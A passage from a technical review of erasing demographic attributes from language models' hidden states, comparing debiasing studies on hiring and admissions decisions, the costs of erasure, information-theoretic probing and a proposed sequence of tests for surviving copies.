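Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, edited far fewer states. They gave Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct short profiles of applicants for university places or jobs, with names that suggested a race. They then trained a method called *distributed alignment search* to find a subspace for race. If $P_R$ projects a state onto the subspace $R$, the method combines a state $h_t$ from one profile with a state $h_s$ from another:

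$$h_t'=(I-P_R)\,h_t+P_R\,h_s$$

Training adjusts the subspace so that this swap gives the decision the model would have made if the first profile had contained the second applicant's name.

The search covered every layer at the token before the name, the ten tokens after it and the last three tokens of the prompt. In Gemma, the swap worked best at the last token of the prompt, where it produced the intended decision up to 85% of the time. At the last token of the name, it did so at most 66% of the time, and at many other positions it did no better than chance. Because names differ in length, tokens in and after the name don't always line up between profiles, so the search may have underestimated how well the swap works there.

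To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the part of the state inside the race subspace with its average over all races. They did this only at the last token and in one layer of an 18-layer model (layer 10 for admissions, layer 12 for hiring). Their bias score is the standard deviation of the yes/no decisions across four races for each profile, averaged over profiles. It ranges from 0, when race never affects the decision, to 50.

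| Test in Gemma | Bias score | Change in overall acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.54 → 5.75 | +5.0 points |
| Hiring | 8.55 → 5.31 | +2.3 points |
| Subspace from admissions, used for hiring | 7.28 → 2.67 | +4.3 points |
| Subspace from running text, used for a bulleted list | 9.50 → 3.11 | −37.2 points |
| Subspace from names, used where the profile states the race | 22.32 → 4.83 | +20.5 points |

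The first two rows show reductions of 57% and 38%, about half on average. The subspace transferred well from admissions to hiring, but not to a new layout. With the bulleted list, the bias score also fell, but mainly because the model rejected nearly everybody, and rejecting everybody gives a score of zero. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire state worked about as well as averaging the race subspace. The edit reduced LLaMA's bias by 32% on admissions but failed on hiring.

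Some bias should survive an edit like this, because later layers can still read the name and any copies of the race information on other tokens. But the subspace was also imperfect. Even the best swap failed 15% of the time, so the remaining bias doesn't prove that copies were responsible.

It's tempting to attribute the stronger result of Karvonen and Marks to their wider coverage, but the two studies differ in many other ways:

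| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and layers | All positions, all layers | Last token, one layer |
| Models | 12 to 27 billion parameters | 2 and 3 billion parameters |
| How they found race | Difference between group averages | Training on swapped decisions |
| Size of the edit | One direction per attribute | 500 dimensions in Gemma, 1,000 in LLaMA |
| Measure of bias | Gap in average interview rates | Spread of decisions on each profile |

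The measures can give different results for the same decisions. Suppose a model accepts only the Black version of one résumé and only the White version of another. The gap in average acceptance rates is zero because the two cases cancel, but a score computed for each résumé is at its maximum. Many individual decisions could therefore still depend on race even when the gap is below 2.5 points.

### Closer comparisons from 2026

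A fair test of coverage would keep the model, direction and prompts fixed and vary only where the edit applies. Two results from 2026 come closer to such a test, although neither involves a language model's representation of its user.

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) examines models that generate images from text. An older erasure method, UCE, represented a phrase only by its last token, so to erase golf balls it edited only "ball". Because "golf" remained, the model often still drew something like a golf ball. Editing every token in the phrase improved the erasure of both golf balls and cassette players. The comparison varies how many of the phrase's tokens are edited and doesn't test later copies of the information.

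In the other result, an edit covered every position but only one layer, and the erased information reappeared. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that estimates how far away galaxies are. After the first of twelve blocks, they used LEACE to erase a galaxy's apparent spread from every position. The $R^2$ of a linear probe for the spread (1 is perfect prediction) fell from 0.903 to about zero. After the next attention step it was back to 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

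Nearly all of the information had survived in a form that linear probes couldn't read, and a single attention step made it readable again. A second eraser at the next layer would have removed this readable form, which is a good argument for scrubbing layer by layer. But the recovery shows only that a probe could read the attribute again, and Zhang and colleagues don't treat it as evidence that the model used the information.

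### When positions encode the attribute in opposite directions

Averaging over all positions has a weakness of its own. Suppose that nouns encode the user's job as $+v$ for nurses and $-v$ for teachers, and commas do the reverse. Let the average state be $m_1$ at nouns and $m_2$ at commas, with equal numbers of each:

| | Nurse | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Average state at nouns | $m_1+v$ | $m_1-v$ |
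| Average state at commas | $m_2-v$ | $m_2+v$ |
| Average over both | $(m_1+m_2)/2$ | $(m_1+m_2)/2$ |

The pooled averages are equal, so the states already satisfy the condition for linear guardedness and LEACE changes nothing. Karvonen and Marks's method would find no direction to edit either. Yet a probe trained only on nouns or only on commas could predict the job perfectly. The model can also recover it, because a head that attends mainly to commas receives the commas' version without the nouns' version to cancel it.

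Exact cancellation is unlikely. If 60% of positions were nouns and 40% commas, the pooled averages would differ by $0.4v$, and removing that direction would hide the job at both. The more realistic danger is that positions use different directions that are not exact opposites. Suppose the group averages differ by (1, 0) at nouns and (0, 1) at commas, with equal numbers of each. The pooled difference is (0.5, 0.5), and projecting out its direction leaves (0.5, −0.5) at nouns and (−0.5, 0.5) at commas. These are 71% as large as the original differences, but they cancel exactly when pooled.

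If $n$ kinds of token encode the attribute in mutually orthogonal directions, projecting out the pooled direction leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-1/n}$ of each difference, or 87% for four kinds and 95% for ten. Erasure makes the pooled averages equal, so the differences left at individual positions cancel in the pool. A probe trained on the same pool will therefore indicate that the attribute is gone, whether or not individual positions still carry it.

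Real models come close enough to these cases to make them a concern. BERT encodes grammatical number in roughly opposite directions for nouns and verbs in its early layers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a direction can also reverse during a conversation. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. After a user declared it "opposite day" and the chat included a few reversed answers, the probe scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

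A probe trained on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts was more stable on general science questions, but it still reversed on questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has conscious experiences after a long discussion about consciousness. Steering along one direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation. An eraser fitted to the first few messages may therefore have a different effect by the twentieth. These results concern how models represent the truth of an answer in different contexts, so they don't show that the representation of a user's job reverses between tokens of one prompt.

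The fix is to compute the difference between groups separately for each kind of token and remove all of the resulting directions at every position and layer. For an attribute with two values, ten kinds of token would need at most ten dimensions per layer, out of the thousands in a state. Choosing which kinds to separate is harder. Grouping by part of speech would catch a conflict between nouns and verbs, but not one between early and late messages.

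### What removal costs

Editing every state at every layer gives each mistake many chances to do harm. The table shows what the edit by Karvonen and Marks did to their four models' accuracy on MMLU and to the share of candidates they accepted under realistic prompts:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
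| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The MMLU losses range from 0.1 to 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. If two groups are equally large and their acceptance rates differ by 12 points, raising the lower rate to match the higher one lifts the average by only 6 points. Closing an equally large gender gap as well would bring the rise to at most 12 points. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient in general.

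Scrubbing with LEACE can also destabilise a model. *LEACE* reports that in early experiments, the states at certain layers of some models grew until the output was no longer a number (NaN). LEACE makes the smallest change on average, but it can lengthen individual states, and repeating it at every layer compounds the effect. To prevent this, whenever LEACE would increase the states' total variance, the paper blends it with a projection that never lengthens a state. The blend still satisfies linear guardedness.

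Erasure can also damage related concepts. An eraser removes whatever varies linearly with the label in its training data. If the nurses in that data write more about hospitals than the teachers do, the eraser will alter states about hospitals. But the harm can be small. In the biography experiment from *LEACE*, erasing gender lowered the classifier's accuracy at naming professions from 79.3% to 77.3%.

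Stronger erasure usually lowers accuracy on the main task more. In one test in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), LEACE reduced a probe's accuracy on the protected attribute only from 88.0% to 84.5%, where chance is 50%, and hardly changed accuracy on the main task (75.8% before and 75.7% after). LEOPARD, a non-linear eraser, reduced the probe's accuracy to 61.1% when it kept only 25 of the 300 dimensions, but accuracy on the main task fell to 68.4%.

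Sometimes the model also needs the attribute. A nurse who asks about drug doses may want a more technical answer than a teacher would. If the model can't represent that the user chose (B), it can't explain why (B) is wrong. Disabling the opinion heads in Llama is a narrower edit, since it stops them from bringing the opinion to the last token but doesn't erase it anywhere else.

An eraser may not cover values that were missing from its training data. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) used LEACE to remove information about a sentence's language from Llama-3.1-8B's states. The edited states no longer grouped by language for languages in the eraser's training data, but some grouping remained for other languages. Similarly, an eraser fitted to nurses and teachers might leave some of the information that identifies a plumber.

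The model's own reply can also reintroduce the attribute, for example by saying "since you work on a ward". An edit at every position also applies to those words, but it removes the attribute from them only as far as its directions for "nurse" also capture "ward". Indirect cues can be very informative. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from résumés and varied only details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The 18 models they tested could still identify the candidates' ethnicity and gender well, and asking for explanations may have made the models' decisions more biased.

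The effects of an attribute can also persist in text that never mentions it. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the name and pronouns changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, it called a candidate's government experience transferable under one name and criticized the same candidate's lack of modern technology experience under another. If the erasure starts only after the model has written such an assessment, the model can still reach the biased decision from that text alone.

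## Testing whether copies remain after removal

Suppose an engineer has tried to erase the user's job from the model's states at every position and layer, and wants to check whether any copies remain. The answer depends on what is reading the states. A program with unlimited computing power might recover the job even if every linear probe fails. And even if a linear probe finds the job easily, the model might not use it.

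An edit has removed the job's *influence* if changing the job no longer changes the model's answers on the tasks tested. It has removed the *information* if no predictor can recover the job from the edited states, but this claim is vague without a specified set of predictors.

### Mutual information and V-information

*Mutual information* measures how much the states reduce uncertainty about the job, with no limit on the predictor. If half the users are nurses and half are teachers, the uncertainty is one bit. If no state occurs for both jobs, the mutual information is also one bit, however complicated the pattern linking states to jobs is.

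Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the drawback with intercepted messages. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. They propose *V-information*, which counts only what a chosen family $\mathcal V$ of predictors can extract. For states $X$ and an attribute $Z$, it is

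$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Z)=\underbrace{\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Z)\big]}_{\text{lowest loss without the state}}-\underbrace{\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Z)\big]}_{\text{lowest loss with the state}}$$

where $f[X](Z)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the true label after reading the state, and $\varnothing$ means that it reads nothing. If the family includes every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

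The two measures differ in the earlier example, where nurses' states are +1 or −1 along some direction and teachers' are 0. The mutual information is one bit, but the V-information for linear probes is zero until an MLP computes $|x|$, which raises it to one bit. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase with processing, much as a single attention step made an erased quantity readable again in the galaxy model.

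*LEACE* gives two conditions for concluding from a failed probe that a model can't use an attribute. No predictor in the chosen family of probes can do better than a constant guess, and the family must be expressive enough relative to the model. Linear probes don't meet the second condition when non-linear layers follow the probed layer.

The choice of probe should therefore depend on the claim. A simple probe is better for showing that a model represents the job, because a strong one might work out the job itself from other information in the activations. But a claim that the job is gone should be tested with a strong probe, since a weak one may miss information that is still there.

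Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the strongest available probe in every case. A probe $q$ with cross-entropy loss $H_q(Z\mid X)$ gives a lower bound on mutual information:

$$I(X;Z)\ \ge\ H(Z)-H_q(Z\mid X)$$

If a probe is right 90% of the time and always gives its guess a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.47 bits, so the states hold at least 0.53 of the one bit. A better probe raises this bound. A probe at chance gives a bound of zero, so the states could still hold none, some or all of the bit.

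### A strong enough reader can recover almost anything

Pimentel and colleagues also noticed an awkward consequence of using mutual information. If no two sentences produce the same state, as they assumed for BERT, each state identifies its sentence and so contains as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly standard conditions and for almost all weights, GPT-style models produce different last-token states for different prompts. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between these states is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume.

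For any two different prompts, some weights give different last-token states, so the distance between those states cannot be zero for all weights. With probability one, random initial weights then fall outside the set where the distance is zero, and any finite number of gradient descent steps keeps them outside it. Different prompts therefore almost surely give different last-token states.

"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" compared the hidden states of about 5 billion pairs of prompts, drawn from a set of 100,000, and found no two identical states in any model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. The paper's algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact prompt from hidden states. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed state, then moves to the next position. For GPT-2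 small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, taking 28 seconds on average.

By this standard, every position after "nurse" holds a full copy of the job, since each position is the last token of the text up to that point. No experiment could then find a later position without a copy, so a useful definition of a readable copy has to specify the kind of probe.

The theorem also gives little evidence about what information the model can use. SIPIT needs the model's weights and the states at every position in a layer, and it runs the model again for each token it tries. An attention head only takes a weighted sum of states and multiplies it by a matrix, so it can't do anything like this search. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last state to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise assumes that a single correct answer exists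 and treats computing it efficiently as the difficulty.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) later qualified the result, pointing out that transformers are not strictly invertible because many of their operations map different inputs to the same output. They are invertible only when the possible inputs are restricted.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no identical states in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at normal precision or after rounding the states to 8 bits, but a few in deep layers after rounding to 4 bits. (Nikolaou and colleagues found none in 4-bit models, but those had rounded weights, not rounded states.)

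von Strauss also divided the distance between two states by the number of tokens that differed between their prompts. For the hardest pairs, this ratio fell as prompts grew longer, which he takes as a step towards practical non-invertibility. Some of the fall may be simple arithmetic, because two long texts differ in more tokens, and the distances between nearest neighbours stayed fairly stable relative to the size of the states.

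SIPIT's guarantee may not cover erased states, because it holds only for errors smaller than half the distance between the closest candidate states, and an eraser can easily move a state further than that. But removing one direction out of thousands makes two states identical only if they differed along that direction alone, so the edited states would usually still identify the prompt, and therefore the job. Measured by mutual information, nearly every linear erasure would count as a failure, even one that left nothing the model could use.

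The theorem matters much more for privacy. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that storing hidden states effectively means storing the user's text, so a company that erased the job from stored states could not assume that nobody would recover it.

### Controls for probes

A successful probe can also mislead. At the word "ward", it may guess that the user is a nurse from the word itself, without any copy of the job. Pimentel and colleagues handle this with a *control function* $c$, which reduces a state to something simpler, such as the identity of its token. The *gain* is the additional information in the full state:

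$$\mathcal G=I(Z;X)-I(Z;c(X))$$

The researcher trains one probe on the state and another on the token alone, then compares their losses. Pimentel and colleagues did this for parts of speech in eleven languages. They estimated that BERT's states held more information than the token alone in only five of them, so most of the part-of-speech information a probe finds in those states may come from the word itself. For grammatical relations between words, the estimate for BERT's states was higher in every language, but by at most 12%.

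Randomised controls help show how much a probe can achieve through its flexibility. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends using them rather than relying on the probe's loss alone, and argues that randomising the labels and randomising the states are equivalent. The amount of training data also matters, and *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) responds to Pimentel and colleagues with a measure that accounts for limited data. Like V-information, this measure can increase with processing.

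### An order of tests

The engineer can start with single positions and work up to the model's behaviour:

| Test | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train a fresh probe at each position | The job remains in a direction the old probe ignores | Many copies remain, each too weak to read alone |
| 2. Try each probe at the other positions | The eraser assumes one format, but positions use several | A copy has a format found at no other position |
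| 3. Train one probe on all positions jointly | Weak or partial copies add up | The format is too complex for the probe |
| 4. Patch edited states into a neutral prompt | The model can decode what the probes can't | The new prompt gives the model no reason to use the job |
| 5. Compare answers on prompts that differ only in the job | The job acts through a route nobody probed | The job remains but doesn't affect this task |
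| 6. Repeat the edit with random directions | The edit "works" by damaging the model | The damage is specific to directions the model relies on |

The prompts should come in matched pairs, such as "I am a nurse" and "I am a teacher" with the same continuation. The edit must be on from the first token, so that the cached keys and values also come from edited states. Fitting the eraser, training the probes and computing the final scores each need separate prompts. The eraser makes the group averages equal across the data it was fitted on, so any small difference between nurses and teachers that remains in one half of that data is reversed in the other half. A probe trained on one half can then score below chance on the other.

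In the nurse's prompt, the first test needs probes at each of the 18 positions after the "B", plus the positions between "nurse" and the "B". In a 32-layer model, the 18 positions alone require 576 probes, one per layer at each position. Even if no information about the job remained, about 29 of these would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. Probes trained on shuffled labels show how high scores can get by chance.

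The second test is most useful on the unedited states, before anyone fits an eraser. If a probe trained at commas also works at nouns, the same directions may encode the job at both positions. If it scores far below 50% at nouns, the two positions encode the job in opposite directions, and an eraser fitted to their pooled average could miss both. A score near 50% may only mean that the formats differ.

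For the third test, concatenating 18 states of 4,096 numbers gives the probe 73,728 inputs. With a few thousand prompts, even a linear probe could fit the training labels perfectly without learning anything that generalizes. Xu and colleagues prove that V-information can be estimated reliably, but larger families of predictors require more data, and halving the error typically takes four times as many examples. Averaging the 18 states would give the probe far fewer inputs, but copies with opposite signs would cancel.

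The fourth test uses the model's own later layers as the probe. The engineer runs a neutral prompt such as "I am a person", inserts edited states from the nurse's run, and asks what the user does for a living. The engineer then does the same with the teacher's edited states. If the answers differ consistently, the states still contain information about the job. This test can detect a single surviving copy because the neutral prompt has no other copies to mask its effect. The engineer can leave on the erasers in the layers above the inserted states to test the edit as it is used, or turn them off to see whether the model could recover the job without them.

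In the fifth test, the engineer should compare both logits and answers, count the changes within each pair, and compute the average change.

The random control in the sixth test is easy to pass. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional state contains on average 1/4,096 of the variance, so removing it usually does almost nothing. A stricter control moves each state in a random direction by the same distance as the real edit. Another control erases an unrelated attribute that the model represents, such as the tense of a sentence.

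### When an old probe fails and a fresh one succeeds

Suppose two coordinates of a state each average +1 for nurses and −1 for teachers. The noise is normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The best linear probe computes $4x_1+x_2$ and checks the sign. The table compares two edits, one that projects out this probe's direction, (4, 1), and one that applies LEACE:

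| Edit | Accuracy of the old probe | Accuracy of a fresh linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Project out the old probe's direction | 50% | 77% |
| LEACE | 50% | 50% |

Both edits force the old probe to give the same output for every state, so its failure is guaranteed and is not evidence about what remains. Projecting out (4, 1) leaves the averages different along (−1, 4), so a new probe can still recover the job from that direction. LEACE subtracts $(4x_1+x_2)/5$ from both coordinates, which makes the averages equal. Elazar and colleagues avoided the problem of relying on the old probe in BERT by probing repeatedly.

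### When the information is present but behaviour doesn't change

The appendices of the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks contain a real example of the reverse. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write brief reasoning and then decide whether to interview each candidate for a job at Meta. On average across four anti-bias instructions, it accepted 87% of both White and Black candidates. When the prompt also said to accept only about the top 10%, it accepted 43% of White candidates and 51% of Black candidates.

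That extra instruction came after the résumé. If Gemini uses a causal mask, as GPT-style models do, the instruction could not have changed the model's states at the résumé tokens. A probe for race trained on those states would score the same in both versions, and probably score well, because the researchers chose names that signal race. The model would therefore have had access to the same information about race when the average gap was close to zero as when it was about 7 points.

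Comparing decisions made without the extra instruction would have suggested that race had no influence, although nobody had removed anything. So the fifth test needs several kinds of prompt and can't establish on its own that the information is gone.

### What the hiring study tested

Karvonen and Marks ran only the fifth test on their edited models. They compared decisions on the same résumé with different names, pronouns or colleges, and found that the average gaps nearly disappeared. They also measured MMLU accuracy and acceptance rates. They don't report probes on the edited states, patching into neutral prompts or a control with random directions in the main text or appendices.

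The reduction in bias held for two companies, with and without the top-10% instruction, and when the only hint of race was a college, so the behavioural evidence is fairly broad. General damage is unlikely to explain the reduction in most of the models, because the edit changed acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points in simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct. A random control would still help with Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose sharply under realistic prompts.

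The averages hide some larger gaps, however. These are the gender gaps in Gemma-3 12B with the Meta prompt, before and after the edit:

| Anti-bias instruction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points, favouring women | 0.5 points, favouring women |
| 2 | 2.7 points, favouring women | no gap |
| 3 | 3.6 points, favouring women | 5.4 points, favouring women |
| 4 | 0.5 points, favouring women | 3.2 points, favouring men |

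After the edit, the average is only 0.7 points in favour of women, partly because the last two rows offset each other. Each row covers 222 pairs of decisions, so 5.4 points is a net difference of 12 decisions, and chance may explain some of it. Even so, gender still seems to have some influence on individual decisions in this model.

The study shows that the edit greatly reduced the influence of race and gender on average, but not that it removed the information. Karvonen and Marks say the edited model may still understand that people stereotypically associate "nurse" with caregiving, an idea linked to gender.

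Training new probes at the tokens after each name would be a fairly easy next step, since the prompts and the edit already exist. If race could be decoded there, the measured reduction in bias would still be valid, but the model could use that information again on a new kind of prompt.
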